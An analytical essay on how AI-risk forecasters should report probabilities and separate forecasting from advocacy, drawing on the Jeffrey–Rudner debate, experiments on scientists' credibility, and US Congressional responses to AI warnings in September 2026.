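Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus, which a doctor may want to give to children and a vet to pet monkeys. Suppose the chance of live virus is 1 in 1,000, the doctor will accept no more than 1 in 100,000, and the vet will accept 1 in 100. A scientist who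 announces that the batch is safe misleads the doctor, and one who announces that it is unsafe leads the vet to reject a usable vaccine. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the doctor can reject the batch and the vet can use it.

Rudner had anticipated this move. He wrote that stating a probability of 1 in 1,000 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 1 in 1,000, which requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that the objection was one of the most serious to his view and might be fatal to it, but argued that it would not show that scientists should accept hypotheses.

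An estimate of extinction from AI shows where each of them is right. Suppose a researcher has two ways of reasoning. The record of past technologies suggests a 1% chance, and the difficulty of controlling a system more capable than its makers suggests 20%. Her answer depends on how far she trusts each:

Equal trust: 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%  
Three times as much trust in the record: 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 20% = 5.75%

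If a minister will act on a probability above 10%, the choice of weights determines the policy. When the evidence settles the weights, Jeffrey is right that the researcher can report her number without considering how bad extinction would be. For AI, very little evidence settles them, so a researcher may unknowingly drift towards equal weights if she fears missing a catastrophe, or away from them if she fears needless regulation. Rudner's rejoinder is therefore strongest when there is little evidence to settle the weights.

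She can reduce the problem by reporting the 1%, the 20% and the weights, so that the minister can change them. But she will still have decided which two ways of reasoning to use, and whether "extinction" covers permanent disempowerment. A speaker at the AAP 2026 conference, a philosophy meeting in Australia, argued more broadly that scientific advisers do much more than report probabilities, because they help choose which actions and outcomes a government considers at all. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* also defends Rudner's conclusion for advisers, partly because public decisions differ from private ones.

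Not every AI forecaster who works with governments is a campaigner. In *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, the philosopher Heather Douglas argues for giving up the ideal of value-free science while keeping a standard of integrity. In her view, values may affect how much evidence an expert demands, but they can't replace evidence. A forecaster can apply this by asking whether their estimate would change if they wanted a different law, because if it would, they are campaigning.

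Sarikaya and Blessenohl (2022), in *Science advice*, propose that scientists should say whatever leads policymakers to accurate probabilities. This rule is useful when words mislead, as the IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" does. But an adviser could also use it to justify exaggeration. An adviser who believes ministers halve every warning might say 10% to make them believe 5%. A minister who took the figure at face value would overestimate the risk by a factor of two, and one who discovered the exaggeration would discount the next forecast even more.

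### What campaigning costs a scientist

Many scientists avoid advocacy because they expect to lose credibility. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether advocacy has this effect in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), an experiment run in the summer of 2014 with 1,235 American adults. Each person read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him. The posts represented six levels of advocacy.

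Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that Wilson's credibility did not suffer when he discussed policy options, urged people to act, or made one specific recommendation. It fell only when he called for new nuclear power plants. ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* adds that his colleagues' credibility was also unharmed in five of the six cases.

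The result is encouraging but limited. If the researchers divided people evenly, about 206 saw each post. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.28 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a loss as small as the one that verbal hedges caused. One Facebook post also can't show how years of campaigning affect a reputation. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the study but warned colleagues not to take it as "a green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions.

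*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023) reports a later experiment, in which Floyd Zhang told a random group of Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal much less, asked for fewer of its articles on vaccines, and trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed.

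The two experiments are consistent if advocates lose credibility mainly with listeners who oppose their position, rather than because of advocacy itself. That would also explain the nuclear result. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* uses the climate scientist James Hansen's support for nuclear energy as its example of issue advocacy, and many people who share his worry about the climate dislike his solution. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who asks for incident reports, which members of both American parties support, risks less credibility than one who asks for a pause in AI development. Neither experiment involved AI forecasters or legislators, so this is an inference.

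### Lawmakers and motives in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, as The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* recounts. Two days later, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

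Several Republicans responded by questioning the companies' motives. Senator Ted Cruz told Raw Story that he saw "rent-seeking", meaning that large companies wanted rules that would shut out competitors (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026). Senator Rick Scott said that when he was governor of Florida, businesses often asked him for regulation because they didn't want competition. Senator Ted Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products. In the House, Representative Troy Downing argued that anyone "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work in their own company, so something else must be going on (Prior, *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*, 2026).

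Downing's argument is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the risk is 10% if every company continues, 9% if one stops alone, and 2% if all of them stop. An executive who believes those figures could keep building while asking the government to stop everyone. But an executive who only wanted to keep out rivals might make the same request, so the request reveals little about the executive's motive.

A suspicious listener should therefore discount the warning, which is different from believing the opposite. Take a senator who puts the chance of serious danger at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose executives would give such a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not:

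1/9 × 90/60 = 0.167, which is a probability of about 14%

Now suppose a researcher would resign in protest 20% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it were not:

1/9 × 20/5 = 0.444, which is a probability of about 31%

The numbers are invented, and the second calculation gives the resignation too much weight as evidence. These companies employ thousands of people, so someone was likely to quit with a warning whether or not the danger was real. Even so, suspicion can't lower the senator's estimate below 10%. It gives no reason to call the danger a "hoax", as Trump did.

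Cruz himself seems to have judged the risk from AI separately from the laws that forecasters propose. Days before the "rent-seeking" remark appeared, he had called the risk catastrophic and recalled asking Musk for the odds that AI would destroy humanity. Musk answered 10–20%, according to Mediafax's *Majoritatea americanilor ce suspendarea dezvoltării IA*, a Romanian report that cites The Guardian.

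Other Republicans took the warnings seriously. Jay Obernolte, who chairs the House AI task force, wanted Congress to act soon and feared "a Chernobyl moment". Senator Josh Hawley told the hearing on 30 September that he didn't know whether the claim of existential risk was accurate. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he proposed making companies liable for harm that their AI agents cause, and rejected an antitrust exemption or any role for the companies in writing the rules. Legislators can support his plan without settling on a P(doom). But liability is better suited to harms like a crashed hospital system than to extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

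### Disclosure and separate roles

The proposals before Congress in 2026 mostly tried to separate the people who build AI from those who judge its dangers. OpenAI asked for independent assessments and rules on reporting incidents (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026). Leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic supported independent watchdogs (WQCS, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). But OpenAI was the most supportive of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself (Gold and Wu, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026).

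Those measures would not separate forecasting from campaigning. After the Iraq inquiries, the British government decided to keep its own argument apart from its intelligence committee's assessment in any public document, and a scientific report could likewise keep its chair's opinions apart from its assessment. A stricter rule would bar the chair from campaigning while in office. That would make the report easier to defend, but it could drive away well-informed people, since those who have thought hardest about AI risk often have strong views about what to do. Pielke asks for less. He wants experts to discuss openly which role they are taking. Rudner similarly wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make.

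A forecaster could do both in a few lines, by naming their funders, any financial stake, the law they want and the assumptions that most affect the number. They should also give the probability with and without that law. Suppose an advocate puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, and thinks it would be 15% if the law passed. The law is then worth the cost on average if:

cost / loss < 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05

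A legislator who heard only the 20% could take the law to be worth four times as much as the advocate believes.

Pielke notes that honest brokers are sometimes unnecessary because rival advocates together cover the options. In September 2026, Congress already had many options, including a requirement that developers be able to shut their systems down, standards for identifying AI agents, liability for developers, and a ban on superintelligence. But members still lacked estimates of how much each measure would lower the risk. A committee of forecasters could supply those estimates, and describe where the forecasters disagreed, without recommending any of the measures.
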